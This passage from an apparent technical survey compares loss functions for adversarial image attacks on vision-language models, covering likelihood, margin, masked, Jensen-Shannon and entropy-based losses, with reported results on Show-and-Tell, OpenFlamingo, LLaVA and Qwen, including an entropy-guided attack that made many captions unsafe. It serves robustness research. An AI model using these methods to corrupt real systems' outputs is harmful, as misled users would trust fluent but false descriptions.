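- Lowering all six tokens to 0.3 gives a loss of 7.22.
- Lowering one token to 0.001 and leaving the other five at 0.9 gives a loss of 7.43.

The likelihood loss ranks the second attack slightly higher, although it has affected only one position. A high loss therefore doesn't guarantee broad damage.

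A higher loss doesn't guarantee that the text has changed, just as with a single word. If no competing token had a probability above 0.3 at any position, the first attack would raise the loss to 7.22, but greedy decoding would still produce the original caption word for word. With a vocabulary of 32,000, only a loss above about 62, six times the single-word limit, would guarantee that at least one original token was no longer the most likely at its position.

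The soft margin, which equals $\log((1-p)/p)$ for a token with probability $p$, gives a rough measure of the effort each attack takes. Lowering one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 raises its margin by 3.0, so doing this at six positions raises the total by 18.3. Lowering one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 raises the total by only 9.1. If the attacker could change each position independently, with the same effort per unit of margin, ruining one word would produce a higher loss with half the effort.

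The gradients point in the same direction. For the second attack, the table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the correct token's logit.

| Loss | At the flipped position ($p = 0.001$) | At each intact position ($p = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Summed likelihood | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Summed margin, no clamp | 1 | 1 |
| Summed margin, $\kappa = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| Any-position margin, no clamp | 1 | 0 |
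| Any-position margin, $\kappa = 0$ | 0 | 0 |

The likelihood loss keeps pushing on every word, but two thirds of its push goes to the word that has already changed, and the five intact words share the rest. Croce, Singh and Hein's bounds for models that label every pixel describe the same effect. The clamped sum puts all its push on the words that are still intact, so it looks like the better design for an attacker who wants to change as many words as possible.

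The clamped sum keeps the clamp's weakness at a single word: with $\kappa = 0$, it stops pushing on "dog" once "puppy" has replaced it. Removing the clamp avoids this but brings the loss close to the likelihood loss. Xie and colleagues' identity for a single word, summed over positions, gives

$$\sum_t g_t = L_{\text{seq}}(x) + \sum_t \log p_{\max,t}$$

where $p_{\max,t}$ is the probability of the strongest rival at position $t$. The two losses therefore differ only in the last term, which rewards a strong rival at each position. Unlike the likelihood loss, the unclamped sum pushes on intact and flipped words equally. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), which attacks text classifiers, drops the clamp so that the loss can still rank several sentences that all fool the model.

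So whether the likelihood loss does broader damage than the margin loss depends on how the margin is defined. Broader damage is plausible when the comparison is with a clamped any-position margin, but has little theoretical support when it is with a margin summed over positions.

### Shared image features

All these calculations wrongly treat the positions as independent. The vision encoder processes the image once, and the language model uses the same output vectors at every step, so the attacker has no separate set of pixels for each word.

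Malik and colleagues measured how far attacks move the image feature vectors in LLaVA, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With the standard CLIP encoder, the similarity between the features of attacked and clean images was about 0.53. In their most robust model, it stayed near 0.95. So the attack greatly changed the undefended model's image features, rather than adjusting them slightly to affect one word.

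This makes an easy attack on only one word less realistic. If the easiest way to make "cow" very unlikely is to destroy most of what the encoder encodes about the scene, "field" will probably become less likely too. But the same reasoning applies to every loss that works through the encoder, including a margin loss that pushes hard enough. Shared features therefore help explain why damage spreads from one word to others, but not why the likelihood loss would spread it further than a margin sum.

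The damage doesn't have to spread when words share features, either. Some words depend mostly on the text before them. For example, "a" would be likely after "stands in" with almost any picture. Different words can also depend on different parts of the features. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attacked images using a label for their main object. LLaVA's general descriptions of two example images became completely wrong, but it still answered most questions about other details correctly.

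Chen and colleagues found a similar separation in an older model, Show-and-Tell. They altered 800 images to make Inception-v3, the model's image encoder, assign each one a chosen wrong class. Both of their attack methods succeeded on every image, but the captions mentioned the chosen class in only 22.4% of cases with one method and 34.5% with the other, even though a much broader category such as "food" counted as a mention of "broccoli".

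*Break the Visual Perception* (2024) reports that attacks aimed directly at the encoder's output carry over from one task to another, unlike attacks computed through the whole model. An attack on one answer's likelihood is computed through the whole model, and it may damage the features only as much as it needs to lower that likelihood.

### Scoring words the model never writes

Under teacher forcing, the loss is still computed on the sentence about "a cow" after the attacked model has written "a dog", so part of the attack targets a sentence the model is no longer writing. This may still help the attacker, because an image change that makes "field" unlikely after "a cow stands in a" will probably also make it unlikely after "a dog stands in a". But the loss doesn't measure the second likelihood, so it can overstate how much of the written answer is wrong.

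Teacher-forced likelihood can also understate the damage. After wrongly writing "dog", the model may add a leash and an owner, even though the teacher-forced probabilities of the later words hardly move. He et al. found that harmful content partly persisted when they removed an attacked image but kept the text generated from it, so earlier words can carry an error forward without the image.

Chen and colleagues dealt with the mismatch in a second kind of attack, which only required certain keywords to appear somewhere in the caption. Because they had no complete sentence to supply as context, they started with the model's original caption and replaced it every five iterations with the model's current one. An untargeted attacker could update the context in the same way, but once the caption has changed from a cow in a field to a man on a sofa, no position in it clearly corresponds to the word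 "field".

### Show-and-Fool: two losses, similar results

The clearest early comparison of the two losses on captions comes from Show-and-Fool, Chen and colleagues' algorithm for attacking Show-and-Tell. Show-and-Tell pairs a convolutional image encoder with a recurrent network that writes the caption, a much older design than LLaVA's or OpenFlamingo's.

The experiments used 1,000 random images from the COCO validation set. Each image's target was a caption the model had generated for a different image, so the model was capable of writing it. The optimiser ran for 1,000 iterations and minimised the squared size of the image change plus a constant times the loss. A search looked for the smallest constant that worked. An attack succeeded only if the caption matched the target exactly or, in the keyword version, contained every keyword.

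The margin loss was a sum of clamped margins in which each target word had to lead by one logit. The likelihood loss for whole captions was the usual summed negative log-probability. In the table, the size of the change is its average Euclidean length over successful attacks.

| Target | Success, margin | Success, likelihood | Change, margin | Change, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 95.4% | 2.21 | 1.86 |
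| One keyword | 97.1% | 99.2% | 1.59 | 1.31 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 96.9% | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 95.7% | 2.63 | 2.12 |

Chen and colleagues described the two losses' results as similar, which is true of the success rates, but the likelihood loss needed image changes 14 to 19% smaller in all four settings. Carlini and Wagner had found the reverse on handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues still recommended the margin loss for general testing, because its gradient doesn't vanish on a defended model. They thought the likelihood loss had performed as well as the margin loss because Show-and-Tell had no defence.

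These experiments don't show which loss is better for an untargeted attack. A targeted attack has to get every token right, and for that goal the likelihood loss and the clamped margin behave alike. Both push little or not at all on a target token that is already nearly certain, so the optimiser concentrates on the tokens that are still missing.

An untargeted attack drives the probabilities of the correct words towards 0, and as they fall, the likelihood loss pushes harder on the words that have already changed, while the clamped margin loss still shifts its push to those not yet changed. Because the two losses concentrate on different words, similar success at producing a chosen caption doesn't predict similar success at disrupting a correct one.

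Untargeted attacks are also much easier than targeted ones, so a loss that is slow to produce an exact sentence could still be very effective at ruining a description. Schlarmann and Hein ran both attacks with the likelihood loss on 100 COCO images, with a budget of 1/255. After ten iterations, the untargeted attack had cut CIDEr to 38.57, while the targeted attack had not succeeded on any image. After 100 iterations, CIDEr was 19.39 and targeted success was 12%. Even after 5,000 iterations, when CIDEr had fallen to 7.49, the targeted attack still failed on 17% of the images.

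Another measurement by Chen and colleagues comes closer to the untargeted case, and it favours the margin loss. They gave the successfully attacked images to Show-Attend-and-Tell, a model they had not attacked, and compared its captions with those it wrote for the original images. They scored the overlap with single-word BLEU, so a lower score means more disruption. When the average image change was about 4.5, the score was 0.35 for the margin loss and 0.44 for the likelihood loss. At an average change of about 11, the scores were 0.34 and 0.37. This is only weak evidence about untargeted attacks, because every image was built to produce a particular caption and the result depends on how well the attack transfers to another model.

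### The missing comparison on current models

No published experiment seems to run untargeted versions of both sequence losses on a current, undefended vision-language model with the same budget and search method. The closest result comes from Malik and colleagues, who tested their most robust model with APGD on the likelihood loss and with two attacks from the Carlini-Wagner family, all at 8/255, and found that it performed consistently across all three.

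That is some evidence against a large difference, but the choice of model limits it. Malik and colleagues had trained this model on images that raise the likelihood loss, so it was already trained to resist one of the attacks being compared. They also report average scores for each attack, so we can't tell from them whether one loss changed a single important noun while another changed the whole sentence.

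A useful test would attack the same images with the summed likelihood loss, the summed margin with and without a clamp, and the any-position margin. Every attack would use the model's own caption of the clean image as the reference, and the test would count the wrong objects, actions and attributes in the caption the model freely generates after the attack. The any-position margin with a clamp at zero should do the least damage, since the attack can stop at "a cow stands". Theory gives no clear reason to expect the likelihood loss to do more damage than the two summed margins.

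## What the attacked model writes

A CIDEr score near zero means a caption shares few phrases with the human-written captions. The caption could be a fluent description of the wrong animal or a string of nonsense. A user would notice the nonsense but might well believe the fluent description, so the outputs matter as well as the scores.

### An early demonstration on OpenFlamingo

In a 2023 paper, Schlarmann and Hein attacked a nine-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo, which joins a CLIP vision encoder to the open language model MPT-7B. For each image, they picked one human caption or answer as the reference and raised its summed negative log-likelihood with 500 steps of APGD. They used 1,000 examples from each of four datasets: COCO and Flickr30k for captioning, OK-VQA for questions that need outside knowledge, and VizWiz for questions that blind people asked. The table gives the results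 for prompts that contained no example images.

| Dataset | Measure | Clean | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CIDEr | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k | CIDEr | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA | Accuracy, % | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz | Accuracy, % | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

At 4/255, the COCO score is below 3.01, the score for randomly shuffled human captions. A human caption for the wrong picture still shares stock phrases like "a man" with the right ones. Captions that score lower probably lack the usual COCO style as well as the right subject.

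Adding four captioned images to the prompt as examples hardly helped. It raised the clean COCO score to 94.56, but the attacked scores rose only to 11.30 and 2.14, even when the attacker left the example images alone. The attack also kept most of its effect when the smallest 40% of its pixel changes were removed, with CIDEr at 24.99 and 3.65 for the two budgets. Schlarmann and Hein expected more iterations to do further damage, and later test procedures are stronger.

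Making the model write a chosen caption was much harder than making its caption wrong, and targeted attacks succeeded only 12% of the time after 100 iterations. Longer targets were also harder to produce. With 500 iterations at 1/255, the model wrote "Please reset your password" for 51.66% of images, but an eight-word false health claim for only 4%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 83.8%.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, found a far wider gap on newer models. They optimised an image to produce a chosen phrase, then used a second network to turn that image into a perturbation, with a budget of 16/255, for ordinary photographs and screenshots. Of 6,615 answers from four open models, 66.4% differed clearly in wording from the answer to the clean image, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the chosen phrase. BLIP-2 produced a third of the answers, none of which changed, so nearly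 all the answers from the other three models did. The comparison with OpenFlamingo is loose because, as Liu and Lao suggest, the second network may lose the details of the phrase.

### Fluent captions of another scene

Schlarmann and Hein printed the captions for eight COCO images at each budget, without picking out the most striking ones. The table shows six of the images.

| Clean image | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
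|---|---|---|
| A herd of horses grazing in a field | A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket | Pitbull getting a flu shot |
| A full view of some Japanese food | (a named tennis player and her husband at an inauguration) | A young boy holding railroad tracks in front of a train |
| A man and a woman sitting at a table in a restaurant | A model of a model railway station | Aiwan-e-Sadr (House of Wisdom) in Islamabad, Pakistan, |
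| A group of elephants standing in a line | A kitten peeking through a | Possum yawning and possum yawning again |
| Banana for drink | A pug in an onion | Armadillo is riding armadillo |
| A group of giraffes in a zoo | A girl surfing in the sand | "spider web", over and over |

At 1/255, all eight captions describe something that isn't in the picture, and they mostly read as normal English. Of the two that aren't in the table, one describes a plane taking off as an actor watching the Super Bowl, and the other describes a toilet covered in graffiti as two men cleaning up an underwater oil spill. None of the eight is offensive, although the attacks of He and colleagues sometimes produced harmful text.

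The fluency is not very surprising, because an attack on the image doesn't change the language model's weights. The model still picks a likely next word given the image features and what it has already written. If the altered features resemble those of another scene, the model should write an ordinary caption for that scene. The loss has no term for what replaces the reference words, which would explain why the new subjects seem so arbitrary.

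*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that damaging the image features is enough to make a model write wrong captions. The attack needs only the vision encoder, with no caption or access to the language model. It lowers the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and attacked images. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, it reduced LLaVA-1.5's COCO score from 115.5 to 7.1. In the paper's printed examples, the captions for three unrelated pictures after the attack mentioned, respectively, a table and a bear, some food, and a game controller.

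They also reported two scores that help to separate grammar from content. ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in a human caption, fell by 46%. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations that the captions mention, fell by 87%. One would expect SPICE to fall much further if the model still writes in the form of a caption but about something else. Schlarmann and Hein did not examine the features in their attack, so it remains a conjecture that these resembled the features of a giraffe or a model railway.

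The loss may also affect the style of the captions. In the table, five of the six clean captions begin with "A". Five still do at 1/255, but only one does at 4/255. The summed loss covers every token of the reference, including an opening "A", so a strong attack could push the model away from that opening and towards the clipped style of a news caption. Six images are too few to establish this.

Some attacks on the likelihood leave part of the scene unchanged. Mei and colleagues compared the captions from their attack with those from a standard APGD attack on the likelihood, also at 4/255. In their three examples, the likelihood attack kept part of the original caption, such as "in the water", "running" or "spraying water". They attribute this to the attack working on the output words, which keeps its errors close to the original sentence. Alternatively, the phrases may have survived because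 they were not in the reference caption, so the loss did not target them directly.

These partial errors are hard to reconcile with the OpenFlamingo captions, which kept almost nothing of the scene at a quarter of the perturbation budget. The cause could be the different models or the number of iterations, since Mei and colleagues ran 100 and Schlarmann and Hein ran 500. In practice, partial errors may be more dangerous, because a user who can partly see the scene has less reason to doubt a caption that correctly mentions the water but names the wrong animal.

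### Repetition and fragments

Three of the six captions at 4/255 repeat themselves. The possum and armadillo captions are still sentences, but the third isn't, because it repeats "spider web" to the end. None of the eight captions at 1/255 loops like that, although "a model of a model railway station" is slightly similar.

The loss doesn't reward repetition directly, because under teacher forcing the attacker never sees what the model writes after its first "spider web". A plausible explanation is that the larger budget pushes the features far from those of any ordinary photograph. The model then gets little usable information from the image and relies more on its own previous words, and each repetition makes another more likely. Schlarmann and Hein did not test this conjecture.

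Unfinished captions are weaker evidence of damage than they look. The kitten caption stops after "through a" and the Islamabad caption stops at a comma, but the model also wrote "A plane takes off from a" for a clean image. These captions probably stop because they reached a length limit, so counting every unfinished sentence as incoherent would overstate the damage from the attack.

### Wrong answers to questions

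When the answer is short, an attacked model has less room to describe a new scene. In the examples that *PDA* (2026) describes, attacked models still answered the question but confused one type of food or soup with another, gave the wrong colour for clothing, or were wrong about whether it was daylight.

The wording of the question probably keeps the reply in the category the question asks about, since a question about colour makes colour words likely whatever the picture shows. Mei and colleagues' measurements of attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from earlier tokens, are consistent with this. In LLaVA, attention from the output to the instruction averaged 0.47 for questions and 0.35 for captions. Attention to the image was slightly lower for questions, at 0.08 against 0.10. But attention weights are only an indirect sign of what determines an answer.

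Yes-or-no questions show a different pattern. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture. With a blank image, the model answered "No" almost every time. When the model had wrongly claimed to see an object in the original image, changing the image tended to move its answer towards "No". The proposed explanation is that the changes weaken the visual features, so the model drifts towards the answer it would give without a picture. Most of this work used ordinary image changes, so it only suggests what an attack might do.

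Mei and colleagues' attack on the encoder gives a stronger hint. It lowered LLaVA's F1 score on POPE from 84.5 to 42.8, which they took as a sign that the attack could increase hallucination. F1 combines the share of present objects that the model confirms with the share of its confirmations that are correct. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, a score of 42.8 means the attacked model denied at least 45% of the present objects, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model also invented more objects than before.

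Some models answer with coordinates rather than words. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attacked small models that locate a person by writing the corners of a box. They placed a digital patch on the person's body and trained it to lower the likelihood of the token that begins the box. The patch is clearly visible, unlike attacks limited to small perturbations. They counted failures only on images where the model could still locate the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size.

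InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin each box with a special token. They failed on 57.7% and 55.2% of the images, and in at least 96% of those failures they wrote no box at all. Qwen3-VL and LFM2.5-VL write coordinates as ordinary text. They failed less often, on 20.1% and 14.3% of the images, and when they failed they always wrote a valid box, either around the patch or somewhere else.

The pattern was different on street photographs, which Liang and colleagues had not used to train the patches. There, the share of images for which InternVL3 wrote no box fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, while the share with a box on neither the person nor the patch rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. Lowering the likelihood of a correct token can thus lead to a missing answer or a confident error, depending on the output format and the images. Software that acts on the box can detect a missing box, but it can't easily detect a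 valid box in the wrong place.

### Does a higher loss make text incoherent?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, argue that an attack on the likelihood conflicts with fluent output. They attack text-only language models by flipping individual bits of the stored weights, and they want the damaged model to give wrong answers in natural language. In their view, raising the cross-entropy inevitably raises perplexity, because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy averaged over the tokens:

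$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token in a given text $y$, and higher values mean that the text was less expected. If $y$ is the reference answer, its perplexity rises with the likelihood loss by definition. But the user reads the model's own output, which can have a low perplexity even when the reference answer's is high.

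The earlier example, "a cow stands in a field", had a perplexity of about 1.67 on the clean image. If an attack lowers the probability of each of its six tokens to 0.01, its perplexity rises to 100. The model might now write "two dogs sleep on the sofa" and give each of those tokens a probability of 0.8, for a perplexity of only 1.25. The two sentences compete directly for probability at the first word, where "a" can have 0.01 and "two" 0.8 because the sum is below 1. After that, their contexts differ, so a low probability for "cow" after "a" doesn't limit the probability of "dogs" after "two".

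An attack could also raise the loss by spreading the probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, any text would then have a perplexity of about 32,000, and the output would be close to random. So a high loss can come with either fluent or incoherent text. A low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense either, because a model stuck in the "spider web" loop may well give each next word a probability close to 1.

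Xu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss on key tokens. It sums the probabilities of the content words from the model's original answer over all output positions and squares the total, which the attacker tries to minimise. A second term penalises high perplexity. They used a language model to score each answer's naturalness from 0 to 100. The table shows their results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after 50 bit flips, with GenBFA, an earlier bit-flip attack, for comparison. Accuracy and naturalness are measured on a set of mathematics questions, and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

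| | Accuracy, % | Naturalness | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.7 | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| Key-token loss and perplexity term | 7.6 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Key-token loss alone | 0.0 | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| GenBFA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 550,000 |

After the full attack, the model gave answers such as that Mauna Kea is the tallest mountain in the world, while after GenBFA it wrote strings of code fragments. But the third row weakens the case against cross-entropy. The key-token loss without the perplexity term also produced gibberish, although it puts no direct pressure on prepositions, articles or other small words. The perplexity term seems to have preserved fluency, and Xu and colleagues did not test it with cross-entropy. Their formula doesn't specify which text the term scores. If it scores the reference answer, it and cross-entropy would cancel each other out, but if it scores newly written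 text, they need not conflict.

WikiText perplexity measures how well the damaged model predicts Wikipedia text, not how fluent its answers are. The judge scored naturalness under lenient instructions, which allowed 60 to 80 points even for text that might be meaningless. A score of 63 therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, although the undamaged model scored only three points higher.

More importantly, flipping bits in the weights can damage the language model itself. An image attack leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's WikiText perplexity stays exactly the same. GenBFA's gibberish is therefore poor evidence of what an image attack would produce. Schlarmann and Hein's small-budget captions are direct evidence that text can stay fluent under an attack on the likelihood.

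An attack can even change the probabilities without changing the text. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked four open models and kept only the images for which the written answer stayed byte-for-byte identical. The attack lowered the model's confidence score when the answer was correct and raised it when the answer was wrong. So a shift in confidence doesn't show that an attack has made the answer worse.

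Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Corrupted but Correct*, for a targeted attack on Qwen2.5-VL. They tried to make the model write "A coconut." for 200 COCO images, and report that the teacher-forced loss for this text can fall to near zero while the model still describes the image correctly. They counted nine such images, but used a different loss, from a first stage that attacked only the vision encoder, without a text prompt. For those nine, the first-stage loss was low but "coconut" never appeared in the free-running output.

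As part of its explanation, the paper reports that "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th after "A" for every image, attacked or clean. A token with that rank has a probability of at most 1/3,488, which alone would keep the average loss over the three target tokens above 2.7. That doesn't fit with a loss near zero on the same text. The constant rank may well be a measurement error, so the paper is only weak evidence for the gap.

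### Longer answers and written reasoning

In a longer answer, a model can add more details that follow from a mistake. In one of Liu and Lao's examples, a model described a clean image as a shipping bill. After the attack, it called the image a payment receipt and listed an account number, a bank name and a branch among the payment details. In another, the attacked model described a screenshot of Python code as a web browser with several open tabs. Both answers read naturally, and the invented details fit the mistaken description. Errors can persist without the attacked image, as He and colleagues found, which suggests that the model's own text helps to sustain them, but Liu and Lao did not test this.

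The number of changed answers is a poor measure of how serious the changes are. For Qwen2-VL, Liu and Lao's text comparison marked every answer as disturbed, but their language-model judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%. Many of the other answers were worded differently but shifted only slightly in topic.

Most evidence about written reasoning comes from related problems. *Losing the Plot* (2025) studied charts with ordinary noise and missing parts. It lists errors such as invented values, trends read in the wrong direction, confused chart elements and unsupported reasoning steps. *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) used misleading text instead of altered images. Models that had first answered correctly often changed their answers and justified the change with confident but invalid arguments. A model misled by an attacked image might make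 similar errors or defend its answer in the same way, and a detailed explanation would then make the wrong answer look better supported.

Looking at the image again may not help, because the model would be looking at the same altered pixels. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model could zoom in on parts of the image and highlight them while it worked out an answer. After a nearly invisible attack, neither step recovered the evidence the model needed, and its answer was wrong. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often these steps fail.

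## Which words of the answer the loss should weigh

The attacker has to change every word of the answer through a single image, so the choice of loss also determines how much effort goes to each word. The plain likelihood sum divides that effort badly. In the invented six-word caption, two thirds of it went to the one word that the attack had already ruined.

This problem first came up in attacks on image segmentation, which address it by giving less weight to pixels that are already misclassified. Some attacks on vision-language models instead ignore the correct answer and raise the model's uncertainty, in one case mainly at the words where that uncertainty was already highest.

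### Taking weight off what is already wrong

A segmentation model gives every pixel a label, such as "grass" or "sky", and the attacker wants to flip as many labels as possible. Croce and colleagues propose two replacements for plain cross-entropy to keep pixels that are already mislabeled from dominating the attack.

Masked cross-entropy drops a position as soon as its label has changed:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(z,y) = \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k z_k = y\right]\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

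The masked loss equals the ordinary loss at a position while the correct label scores highest there, and drops to zero once another label overtakes it. The loss therefore jumps at every flip, and because a flipped pixel no longer contributes, it can return to the correct label while the attack works on other pixels. The jumps also interfere with APGD, which sets its step size by checking whether the loss rises. Croce and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the mask only when they compute the gradient.

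Their other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both the prediction $p$ and the one-hot label $e_y$ with the midpoint between them:

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(e_y\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y)$$

With a one-hot label, this simplifies to an expression in the probability of the correct label alone:

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_y\log p_y - (1+p_y)\log(1+p_y)\right]$$

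The value is 0 when the model is certain of the correct label and can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69. Its gradient in the logits is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{JS}}}{\partial z_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y\log\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}\,\left(\mathbb{1}[k=y] - p_k\right)$$

Every entry approaches zero as $p_y$ does, so a lost position's influence shrinks gradually instead of vanishing at once. The push on the correct label is strongest when its probability is about 0.32.

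For the six-word caption in which one word has fallen to 0.001 and five remain at 0.9, the losses divide their push like this:

| Loss | Push at the ruined word | Push at each intact word | Share on the ruined word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.999 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.034 | 2% |

Bounding the loss also changes which attack scores higher. Under the likelihood loss, the attack that ruined one word scored 7.43 and the one that lowered the probability of all six words to 0.3 scored 7.22. Under the Jensen-Shannon loss, they score 0.87 and 2.05, so the broad attack scores clearly higher.

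The next table shows the percentage of pixels that two segmentation models still labelled correctly after 300 iterations of the attack. Croce and colleagues trained both models on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Before the attack, the scores were 93.4% for the undefended model and 92.7% for the one trained to resist attacks.

| Model and budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked |
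|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 0.25/255 | 76.6 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| Undefended, 1/255 | 17.2 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Robust, 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Robust, 8/255 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Robust, 12/255 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 38.6 | 31.5 |

SegPGD and CosPGD are earlier attacks that reweight the cross-entropy. SegPGD starts with weight only on the correct pixels and moves towards equal weights by the last iteration. CosPGD gives less weight to pixels that the model confidently gets wrong. This comparison doesn't include the unweighted sum, so the table doesn't show how much reweighting helps.

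The differences between the old and new attacks also reflect both the loss and the search method. Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD with a fixed step size, but ran their own losses with APGD and a budget that started at twice the allowed size and shrank in stages. They found that the shrinking budget alone strengthened attacks, most of all at 12/255, where their losses have the largest lead. The last two columns share a search method, so comparing them is fair.

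Masking works best at the largest budget, while the Jensen-Shannon loss is slightly better at 4/255. Croce and colleagues suspect that with a large budget most flipped pixels end up far from the decision boundary, where they seldom flip back and can safely be ignored, while with a small budget many stay close to the boundary, so the loss must keep acting on them. This explanation fits the robust model, but it fits the undefended one less well, since masking is better there even at 0.25/255, when 71% of the pixels are still correct.

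### What changes when the positions are words

Under teacher forcing, the model scores all the tokens of a caption in one pass, much as a segmentation model labels all the pixels at once. An attacker could therefore use either loss in a captioning attack without changing the formula. Croce and colleagues tested the losses only on segmentation models, so we can only infer how well they would work on text.

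Unlike a pixel, which has a single correct label, a word may have harmless substitutes. Masked cross-entropy stops pushing down the probability of "dog" once "puppy" becomes more likely, a weakness it shares with the clamped margin. The Jensen-Shannon loss does better because it still pushes "dog" down at close to its maximum strength when "puppy" is narrowly ahead and "dog" has a probability of 0.42.

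The mask has an accidental advantage with human captions, though. In "a cow stands in a field", the model gives "is" a higher probability than "stands" even on the clean image, so the mask removes "stands" from the start. With the plain sum, about a third of the push would go to that word, which the model wasn't going to write.

Pixel accuracy counts every pixel equally, but readers don't give every word of a caption equal weight. One version of Croce and colleagues' masked loss divides each pixel's term by the number of training pixels in its class, so that large regions such as the sky don't outweigh small objects. An attacker on captions could similarly give rare words more weight than "a" or "in", much as CIDEr does. Xu and colleagues' key-token loss, which counts only content words, is a cruder version of the same idea.

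The biggest difference from segmentation is that the words come in order. After an early error, the positions that the mask treats as intact may belong to a sentence the model is no longer generating. Reverting to the correct word also matters more than recovering a pixel. If "dog" reverts to "cow", the model may recover the whole caption, whereas one recovered pixel hardly changes a segmentation map.

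### Raising uncertainty instead of lowering likelihood

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_k p_t(k)\log p_t(k)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ tokens are equally likely. The formula doesn't use a reference answer, so an attacker can raise entropy without knowing a correct caption.

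A model's uncertainty doesn't determine whether its answer is wrong. In the four-word example with "dog", "puppy", "cat" and "car", the entropy on the clean image is 0.77, out of a maximum of 1.39. The altered image that made the model 97% sure of "puppy" had a likelihood loss of 5.03 but an entropy of only 0.17, so an attacker maximising entropy would rate it worse than the clean image. With logits of 3, 2.9, 2.9 and 2.9, the entropy is almost exactly at its maximum, but greedy decoding still outputs "dog".

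The two losses push on different words as well. The gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\left(\log p_k + H\right)$$

On the clean image this comes to $-0.29$ for "dog", $+0.15$ for "puppy", $+0.09$ for "cat" and $+0.05$ for "car". "Puppy" gets 53% of the upward push, compared with 84% under the likelihood loss, and the two less plausible words share the rest. As before, these values describe the logits and don't measure how changes to the pixels can affect them.

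MIE, which Liu, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, raises uncertainty throughout the caption. According to He and colleagues, it maximises the entropy of the output scores, the attention weights and the model's internal vectors at every position. He and colleagues doubted that every position was worth attacking. Earlier research on text-only reasoning models had found that a minority of high-entropy words determine where the text goes next, while low-entropy words mostly follow from what the model has learned. He and colleagues expected captions to behave similarly.

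*High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) first appeared in December 2025 under a different title and was revised in May 2026. The attack starts from the caption the model writes for the clean image. It ranks the caption's positions by entropy, keeps the top fifth, and changes the pixels to raise the average entropy there. Every 50 steps, it reselects the positions using the caption the model now writes. The full version, EGA, also attacks any position whose word had often changed in attacks on other images, so it usually covers somewhat more than a fifth of the caption.

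Updating the caption during optimization strengthened the attack. When He and colleagues kept the original selection throughout, CIDEr dropped by 0.64, compared with 0.87 when they updated it every 50 steps. Updating at every step gave a drop of 0.88 but took almost six times as long. The update changes both the selected positions and the text used as context, so this experiment can't show which matters more. It is still direct evidence that an attack is weaker if it keeps scoring a caption the model no longer generates.

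### Nearly equal scores, very different captions

The main experiment tested three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B) on 1,000 COCO images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 300 attack steps. Each cell below gives the drop in CIDEr, then the share of attacked captions that an automatic judge labelled unsafe, for example because they described violence or contained hate speech.

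| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD baseline | 0.84; about 1% | 0.79; under 2% | 0.83; under 2% |
| MIE, all positions | 0.89; 11% | 0.91; 19% | 0.89; 17% |
| EGA, selected positions | 0.88; 35% | 0.86; 30% | 0.85; 39% |

The three attacks on Qwen are roughly equal by CIDEr alone, but EGA made about one in three captions unsafe, while the PGD baseline produced wrong captions that were almost always harmless. EGA had this effect on ordinary photographs, without any unsafe text as its target.

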